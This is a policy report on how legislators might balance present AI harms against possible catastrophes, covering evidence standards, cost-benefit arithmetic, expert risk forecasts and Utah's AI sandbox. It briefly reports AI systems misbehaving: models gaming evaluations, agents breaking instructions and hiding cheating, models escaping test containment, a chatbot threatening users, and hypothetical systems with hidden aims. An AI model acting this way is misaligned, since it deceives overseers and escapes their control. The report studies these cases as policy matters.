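In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI and jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify the government stopping companies from selling dangerous products. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan point to freely available tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited from these tools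 because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which would obstruct a terrorist whether or not a chatbot had helped.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that legislatures cannot rely on slow adoption to give them time against attackers, as it does in other areas. Attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Restricting access to the strongest models might help, but Kapoor and Narayanan think it would do so for only months, because freely downloadable models are not far behind.

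The AI Futures Project objects that some dangers need different rules altogether, and compares them to espionage. Good passwords and spam filters are enough against ordinary criminals, but an organisation targeted by a foreign intelligence agency must also check whether its own staff are loyal. If an AI system more capable than its supervisors had hidden aims, ordinary security might fail, and giving defenders more AI would not help if their systems shared those aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They support open models and wide access because these prevent a concentration of power, but they admit that the same policies could make an uncontrollable system harder to contain.

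They also expect organisations to catch dangerous systems early, because a system has to behave reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The break-ins of July 2026 complicate that expectation because the damage happened during testing, which was supposed to catch such systems. But at Anthropic a badly configured network let the models out, and careful, ordinary precautions would have kept them in. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary remedies are more readily available than either side admits, though it acknowledges that OpenAI's agents broke instructions and covered up cheating in the Hugging Face case.

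The argument that present rules build capacity to handle later dangers supports some present-harm laws much more than others. Money for hospital cybersecurity protects patients from today's criminals and would still help against a far more capable attacker. FTC staff who pursue platforms over fake images learn how to handle complaints but not how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

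Resilience also needs a great deal of legislative attention. A licensing rule for frontier models could take a single bill, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that the president can impose some restrictions alone. But protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and laboratories would need laws and money from many committees, followed by years of cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at this kind of work. By May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

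### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Bender and Hanna argued in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*, that predictions of AI doom are another form of hype. According to John Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they think stories about murderous machines imply that the products are extraordinarily powerful and that the public must entrust its fate to their makers. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies' warnings are part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. Like Timnit Gebru, Bender sees the warnings as a diversion, in her case from environmental damage and exploited workers. Andrew Griffin, a journalist at The Independent, adds in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* (2026) that a company can follow its warning by asking for more money and looser rules to build a benevolent version of the technology.

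The events of late 2026 fit that account badly. After the September call for a slowdown, Dario Amodei proposed legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other things, it would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company that only wanted to keep regulators away from its products would be unlikely to ask for this.

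Critics called the request self-serving as well. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry is that established companies could afford to comply and newcomers could not. The technology newsletter Stratechery judged Amodei's proposal unrealistic and mostly "geared to political control of AI". Breakthrough Journal notes a suspicion that companies want a break from a very expensive race. Different critics have therefore explained the same warnings as a way to get looser rules, stricter rules, or lower spending. Because self-interest could explain any of these aims, it does not help a legislator decide whether a particular bill is good.

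Companies can also profit from dismissing the danger. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that an IBM executive told a Senate briefing that AI was not an existential risk and that the United States did not need to license it. IBM preferred to let courts hold developers and users liable for harm. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023, on AI and other issues. Some people who warn of extinction have also left the industry, including Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

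Prospect complains that journalists treat insiders as the experts and critics only as sceptics. Legislators could address this problem in their own hearings, without having to determine anyone's motives, by inviting more witnesses who have no stake in AI companies. New Jersey's study committee, which had many industry members, could have benefited from this change.

### The evidence dilemma

A preference for present harms easily becomes a rule that legislators should wait until harms can be measured. The most widely used description of the problem with waiting is the "evidence dilemma", set out by Bengio and colleagues in a report that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and drew on more than 100 experts. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and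 those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

The 2026 edition suggests that waiting may not bring better evidence. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a test may fail to reveal a dangerous ability before release. Companies already act on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

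This edition is also narrower than the 2025 one. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which other bodies, including a United Nations panel, are assessing. It still covers fake intimate images, along with cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control. A legislator who used its table of contents as a list of priorities would miss hiring bias.

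Acting too early and acting too late are both worse mistakes for a legislature than for a company. Replacing a bad law takes another committee slot and another vote, so an early error can last for years. A late start is also worse because bills move slowly. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in a 2024 report that waiting for concrete harms from frontier systems would almost certainly mean regulating too late, according to Roll Call.

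### The demand for evidence and its critics

In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed their state's bill on catastrophic AI risks, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked for an approach based on evidence. In an article that year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

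Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think requiring too much of it before acting leads to the neglect of some risks and makes evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Even when a record is available, it can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986.

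People can also demand proof of present harms before legislating. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there had been no massive evidence of it. A strict rule of waiting for proof would therefore delay laws on hiring bias too, at least until someone measured the bias properly.

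Their most pointed comparison is with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. They place a passage from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on smoking and a 1990 argument against action on climate change, and the passages sound alike. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Much of the evidence about loss of control over an advanced AI system does not exist yet. The comparison fits hiring software better, since employers and vendors hold data they have reasons not to publish.

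Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose. Disclosure would have helped readers, but it would not have changed whether the argument was sound.

The AI Futures Project argues against waiting, saying that people who are very uncertain about a danger often behave as if they were certain it was safe. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic, while others thought this needed too many unproven assumptions and relied on the fact that most feared disasters do not happen. The group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, so one example cannot show how often a warning deserves a response.

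Narayanan and Kapoor defend a high standard for a different reason. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle applies much more to a ban or a licence than to a duty to publish information. The AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply it evenly, since laws against discrimination also rest on beliefs that some people dispute.

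### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way around the dilemma by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

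They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models and reporting of serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, while Britain and the United States each met only one, by having a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues answer two likely objections. The first is that these rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the same work voluntarily. The second is that information gathered now will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

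People on opposite sides of the dispute agree with much of this. Narayanan, who was also one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Kapoor have endorsed "evidence-seeking policies". The AI Futures Project supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reports, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The break-ins give the idea practical support, since Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

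New York City's hiring law is also a process rule, but it produced very little data. Such a rule produces evidence only if it defines who must report and someone checks that they do.

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of some extra paperwork for companies negligible compared with the risks, but they do not count the time legislators would spend on the rules. The FRONTIER Act contains the kind of process rules they recommend, and in mid-September it was still waiting for a hearing.

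## The case for putting possible catastrophes first

The argument for taking up a bill such as the FRONTIER Act before one that addresses harm people are already suffering usually combines four claims: a catastrophe would cause vast losses, people might never recover from it, protection takes years to build, and few others are working on the problem.

Even a small cut in the chance of a huge loss saves many lives on average. The loss might also be permanent. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war from which civilisation recovered after several thousand years would not count. Legislators can replace a bad law on fake images, but nobody could correct a mistake that ended in human extinction.

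The claim about time is old. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote widely on law and economics, argued in the 2004 book *Catastrophe* that the danger would be greater in several decades than it was then. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner took some comfort from this because it left time to prepare if the work began at once, but more than twenty years of that time have now passed.

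*Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Posner's view that people find it hard to take an event seriously when there is no record from which to estimate its frequency. Markets may not make up for this neglect. Kolt (2024) argues that companies building AI do not bear the cost of harms spread across a whole society, and that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks. Voters add little pressure because they barely reward prevention. If all this is right, an hour spent on catastrophe should achieve more than an hour spent on a crowded subject. But the argument from neglect is weaker than it was in 2024, because state legislatures and Congress now give catastrophe much more attention, and a subject can also be neglected because nobody knows what would help.

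### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two bills each need 20 hours of legislative time, and the legislature has time for only one.

Bill A deals with a harm that kills 500 people a year. It would cut those deaths by 20%, saving 100 lives a year. It has a 60% chance of passing, so on average the 20 hours save 60 lives a year. This average is the expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

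Bill B addresses an event that would kill 10 million people and has a yearly probability of *p*. The bill would cut *p* by 5% of its value, and it has a 10% chance of passing. In expectation, it would save 10 million × 5% × 10% × *p* = 50,000 × *p* lives a year.

The bills save the same number of lives on average when 50,000 × *p* equals 60, which makes *p* 0.12% a year, or about one chance in 830. If *p* is 0.001%, Bill B saves an average of half a life a year and Bill A is far better, but if *p* is 1%, Bill B saves 500 and is far better. Two legislators who care equally about every life can therefore disagree completely about how to spend the 20 hours because they disagree about *p*.

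The other inputs matter as much. If Bill B would cut the danger by 1% instead of 5%, the break-even point rises to 0.6% a year. If a crisis raises Bill B's chance of passing from 10% to 30%, the break-even point falls to 0.04%. A sponsor might reasonably draft Bill B now, spend the 20 hours on Bill A, and wait for a policy window, although the crisis that opens it could be the event Bill B is meant to prevent.

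### What cost-benefit analysis supports

Posner's book treated asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism as problems for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires putting a price on the worst outcome. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that a hostile review in Mises Daily presented as absurd. At that price, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million a year, so a government could justify spending up to that much each year to eliminate the risk.

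Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, uses tsunamis to show why a precaution's yearly cost should be compared with the yearly loss it prevents. Sirens and better emergency services would have saved many victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami, probably for less than the expected losses. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more, but in most places its yearly cost would exceed the yearly loss it prevented. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, questioned whether a single simple method could assess dangers as different as the four in Posner's book.

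Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and count only American lives. They use Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

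If 5 billion of at most 9 billion people die, each person has at least a 5/9 chance of being among them. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives across 330 million people. American agencies put a money value on saving a life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost.

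Those are their cautious assumptions. With a 0.5-point reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on any view about the value of future generations.

The argument depends mostly on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would fail their cautious test if the true reduction were below about 0.062 percentage points.

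AI is also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it, which by the same arithmetic would be justified if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. Nearly all the rest of the itemised cost is for pandemics, and they say those measures would be worthwhile just to make another COVID-19 less likely. A legislator could therefore vote for most of the money without accepting any forecast about AI. The analysis also measures cost in dollars, but a committee chair with one free slot needs to weigh lives against hours.

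*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more drastic result, using an economic model in which transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction, even at a level of risk consistent with the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose estimate is at the bottom of the experts' range. However, that figure is for removing the risk entirely, which no bill before any legislature would do.

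### Deciding without a probability

Many possible AI catastrophes involve uncertainty in Knight's sense rather than risk. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks what regulators should do when they can describe the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them.

Legislators sometimes don't need a precise estimate of a rule's benefits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worthwhile anywhere in that range. This is breakeven analysis, and the invented example uses a similar method to find how high *p* would have to be. The method fails when the possible benefits range from nothing to preventing human extinction.

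Under a stricter rule, called maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds. Applied to AI, the rule could justify strong precautions against the worst case even if nobody can estimate how likely it is.

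The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when people cannot judge the odds, care little about gains beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept the worst result. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI may meet most of these conditions, but it seems to fail the one about gains, since people build advanced systems because they expect a great deal from them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation for existential risks because it would delay extraordinary benefits.

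Sunstein accepts that maximin goes wrong when avoiding the worst case imposes high costs, gives up possible "miracles" or creates new, uncertain dangers. A ban on advanced AI could do all three, for example by leaving the technology to a less careful government. In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein judged the rule generally bad for regulation but attractive in some conditions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. He comes close to asking decision theorists for help at the end of the 2024 essay.

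These objections apply much less to process rules such as incident reporting, so the precautionary argument is a fairly good reason to spend time on such rules but a disputed reason to spend time on bans. Daniel Farber warns against the opposite mistake, in which analysts treat the probability of an unquantifiable catastrophe as zero by leaving it out of the comparison.

### Current estimates of the danger

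Many people have estimated the probabilities anyway. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the next five years. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

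The study's threshold explains part of this. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. By one estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far above that financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn readers not to combine the 18 probabilities, because the outcomes probably overlap. Experts also rated only the risks in their own field, and people may tend to work on risks that already worry them.

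When the experts assumed that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and by 8 points to 9% for AI pursuing unintended goals. If they are right, mitigation could roughly halve these dangers, a far larger effect than Bill B's 5%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so nobody can credit the improvement to a particular law. The estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm and from unemployment also stayed above 10%, so even a legislator who ranks risks this way would not necessarily put rogue AI first.

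Forecasters consider much larger disasters much less likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. One question was about the chance, by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 1% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 5% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

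An earlier project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts also gave risk estimates several times higher than those of superforecasters.

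| Who | Outcome caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Experts, slow progress, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 1% |
| Experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2050 | 5% |
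| Experts on dangerous capabilities, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |
| General public, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 35% |
| Experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% |

Well-informed people therefore disagree mostly about the largest disasters. Superforecasters thought extinction less likely than the experts did, but were slightly more confident that AI would cause a serious accident or attack. Some people don't think the risk of extinction is small. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts it higher over ten years than the median AI expert in 2022 did for the period to 2100. All the surveys in the table predate the July 2026 break-ins.

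The 2026 forecasts can be put into the invented example. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the 1% forecast for slow progress is about 0.04% a year, and the 5% forecast for rapid progress is about 0.21%. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be about 33 million people. Bill B would then save nearly 70 expected American lives a year in the slow scenario, close to Bill A's 60, and about 345 in the rapid one. If the legislature also counted foreigners, Bill B would save more than 1,600 expected lives a year even with slow progress. These results depend on the invented figures for how much Bill B would achieve, but they suggest that expectations about the speed of AI progress and the weight given to foreign lives could determine the choice between the bills.

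### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that legislators should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways, none of which works here. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

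A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small probabilities are reliable. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This cautious forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet such events are so rare that the error hardly affects the score. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better, and under another about a trillion. Success at predicting elections is therefore very little evidence about whether somebody's 1% estimate for extinction should be 0.0001%.

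Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk of extinction, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk but set them aside, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

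Shulman and Thornley accept that no global catastrophe of the kind they study has happened, so they cannot use past frequencies. They rely instead on near misses, trends and published estimates, and argue in effect that the risk only has to be above some low value to justify a policy. In the invented example, a legislator needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 0.12%. That is much easier to judge when experts put the danger at 5% a year than when they put it at 0.1%.

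A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A legislator who declines to estimate *p* still has to decide how to spend the 20 hours, and one who cares only about expected lives and gives them to Bill A is acting as if *p* were below 0.12%.

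But another reader pointed out that a legislator also needs to know how much a law would change the chance of catastrophe, which is harder to estimate for AI than for asteroids. An asteroid follows its course whether or not anyone prepares, whereas AI companies already work on making their products controllable because customers want that. It is hard to predict what would happen without a law, so the 5% in Bill B would be even harder to defend than *p*.

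Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their objection is strong against a ban that only a high estimate could justify, but weak against a few hearings on the subject, which restrict nobody and may show whether any of the estimates has a basis.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think the promise is almost certainly false. But if the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance of getting it has a higher expected value than keeping your wallet, so maximizing expected value means handing over the wallet. If a legislature reasoned this way, whoever described the biggest disaster could take up all of its time.

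Economists have had a version of this argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down when there is some chance of unlimited loss. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction* reports William Nordhaus's reply. Nordhaus calculated that, by Weitzman's reasoning, the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, though people plainly do not behave that way.

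Shulman and Thornley raise a similar objection to some of their own allies. Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, often argue that extinction is overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley say this "overshoots", because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies for a minute reduction in risk. Voters would not accept that. Their own method avoids the problem by limiting spending to what people now alive will pay for their own safety.

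The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, 1% to 5% by 2050, is also the sort of risk that people routinely insure against. Anyone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can reasonably object that this is Pascal's mugging, in which people are persuaded to act on a tiny chance of a huge loss, but they are then disputing the estimate.

If *p* is exactly 0.12%, the two bills tie, but Bill B is still far less likely to save anyone. The chance that the 20 hours prevent a catastrophe in a given year is 0.12% × 5% × 10%, or about one in 167,000. Bill A has a 60% chance of passing and would then save about 100 people every year. A legislature that passes dozens of laws like Bill A can expect the successes and failures to average out. One that works on bills like Bill B will almost certainly see no benefit during any member's career, even if the work was worthwhile. Whether that should count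 against Bill B is a question about values. Governments do fund other protections that most people will never need, such as flood defences against a once-in-a-thousand-years storm.

Possible catastrophes also compete with one another for legislators' time. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that judging each disaster separately can mislead, because each one changes how much people should pay to prevent the rest. A legislator persuaded by the argument for prioritizing AI risk should therefore ask whether the same 20 hours would do more against pandemics.

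### Errors in the arithmetic of extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom once calculated that humanity's future could hold at least 10 million billion lives. As the philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad thinks such figures are far too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objects that these calculations confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignore the other dangers humanity will face, and neglect how populations grow and shrink.

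A simple calculation shows how much the first two errors matter. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more full centuries on average. A law that cuts this century's risk to 19% but leaves later risks unchanged raises that average to 4.05, a gain of five years. In general, the gain in centuries is the cut in this century's risk divided by the risk in each later century. If the risk in each later century were only 0.01%, the same law would gain 100 centuries. So people most pessimistic about the long run have the least reason to think that one law greatly extends humanity's expected future, unless they also expect the danger to fall sharply after a difficult period.

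The population error also inflates estimates of the lives at stake. These estimates often assume that Earth will hold as many people as it can support, though falling birth rates could leave far fewer.

Thorstad (2024) concludes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the corrections may be large enough to threaten the moral case for reducing existential risk. They weaken the cost-benefit case much less. Shulman and Thornley count only the risk in a single decade and the lives of people already born, so a later catastrophe would undo much of the benefit only if it came soon. The invented example also counts only deaths in a single year. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of a lobbyist who multiplies a small probability by trillions of future people, but a legislator can leave those people out of the calculation and still favour Bill B.

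### Which legal measures look feasible

All these calculations depend on the chance that a legislature will pass something useful. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) studied that question for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over the three rounds of their Delphi study.

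The experts rated most of the measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They considered the two most promising measures to be incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts thought that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

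Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government. They also favour well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for dangerous flaws. The experts gave measures like the stricter versions of the invented Bill B a poor chance of passing. A disclosure bill with a 40% chance of passing would reduce the expected danger more than an audit bill with a 10% chance, even if it cut the danger by only a third as much once passed.

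The panel had only 24 members, who made their feasibility judgments before the break-ins, the September warnings and the midterm elections. States have so far moved first, as the panel expected, but its doubts about federal action look less secure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market, using an export-control directive that required no committee slot or floor time.

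## Regulatory sandboxes and pilot programmes

Legislators choosing between two bills usually have to guess how much each would achieve. For some AI problems, they can first test a product or policy with a few people for a short time. This works best when a problem's users, location, duration and worst outcome are limited, so that people can see that a response has failed and undo it.

An app that renews prescriptions for blood pressure pills is a fairly good example of a product that can be tested in a sandbox. A state can restrict the app to its own residents and to certain medicines, have doctors check every decision, and switch it off. The state can reliably undo the policy, but a patient who gets the wrong pills may still suffer lasting harm.

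Being able to measure a risk is different from being able to contain it. Platforms can count the fake intimate images they remove, but nobody can confine the images to a small trial group. A medical AI tool that no patient has used has no track record, but a regulator can limit its first use and record the results.

### Sandbox, pilot, waiver and testing facility

A pilot programme is a small trial of a policy or service, run to learn whether to extend it. A city testing a parking chatbot in one district, for example, may not need any change in the law. A waiver is permission to ignore a rule, and the company that gets one may not have to report anything back. A testing facility gives developers equipment, data or realistic conditions for checking a product before selling it. The European Union helps pay for several, including ones for healthcare and farming.

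In a regulatory sandbox, firms try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed for a set time. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a pilot that runs in a sandbox and depends on a waiver. Some sandboxes relax no rules, and a sponsor can call a bill a sandbox when it is mostly a waiver. A legislator can usually tell a sandbox from a waiver by checking whether firms must report their results, who verifies them, and what happens when the trial period ends.

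### How a sandbox works

Utah's scheme is a useful model because both its rules and its agreements are public. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which legislators amended in 2026, a company first tells the state's AI office what its product does, which rule stands in the way and who would use it. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it can monitor the risks. The test must also be small enough for those risks.

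The company then negotiates an agreement with the office and the agency that regulates its field. The office cannot approve a test alone, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside clinicians review medical proposals, and most applicants go through several rounds of changes. The company may suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the agency must accept them.

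The agreement can set a rule aside, reduce fines, or give the company time to fix a breach before any penalty. Laws the agreement does not name still apply. The state can instead sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing rule applies to the product. This may be enough for a company that is unsure whether its product is legal.

Each agreement also limits how the product can be used, for example by area or by the number and type of users. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time, so a test can run for three years. The office must audit the company during that time. Companies in the prescription trials report monthly. In the newer trials, where AI recommends treatments, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every decision.

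The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the old rule applies again. Before 30 November each year it must send its findings, a list of agreements and any recommended laws to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee.

This arrangement saves a great deal of legislative attention. Legislators passed one act to set up the office and a few to adjust its work, while officials handle individual products. But the annual report only gives a committee information, and to act on it, someone still has to draft a bill, find a hearing slot and win the votes.

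### From chatbots to prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature created the office in May 2024. Its main programme, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, chooses subjects to study and recommends legislation. Zachary Boyd, the mathematician who directs the office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators could get stuck "because regulation tends to move slowly". He wanted innovators to be able to go ahead without waiting years for the government.

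The office first took up mental health chatbots, as Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024) reported. It signed an early agreement with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which applies to every company in the field. The law limits what mental health chatbots may do with users' personal information and requires them to disclose that they are chatbots.

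This is Utah's clearest case of study leading to a law, but it is weak evidence for sandboxes. The legislature acted within a year of the office choosing the subject, which left little time for a trial to produce results. The office's research and consultation probably mattered more.

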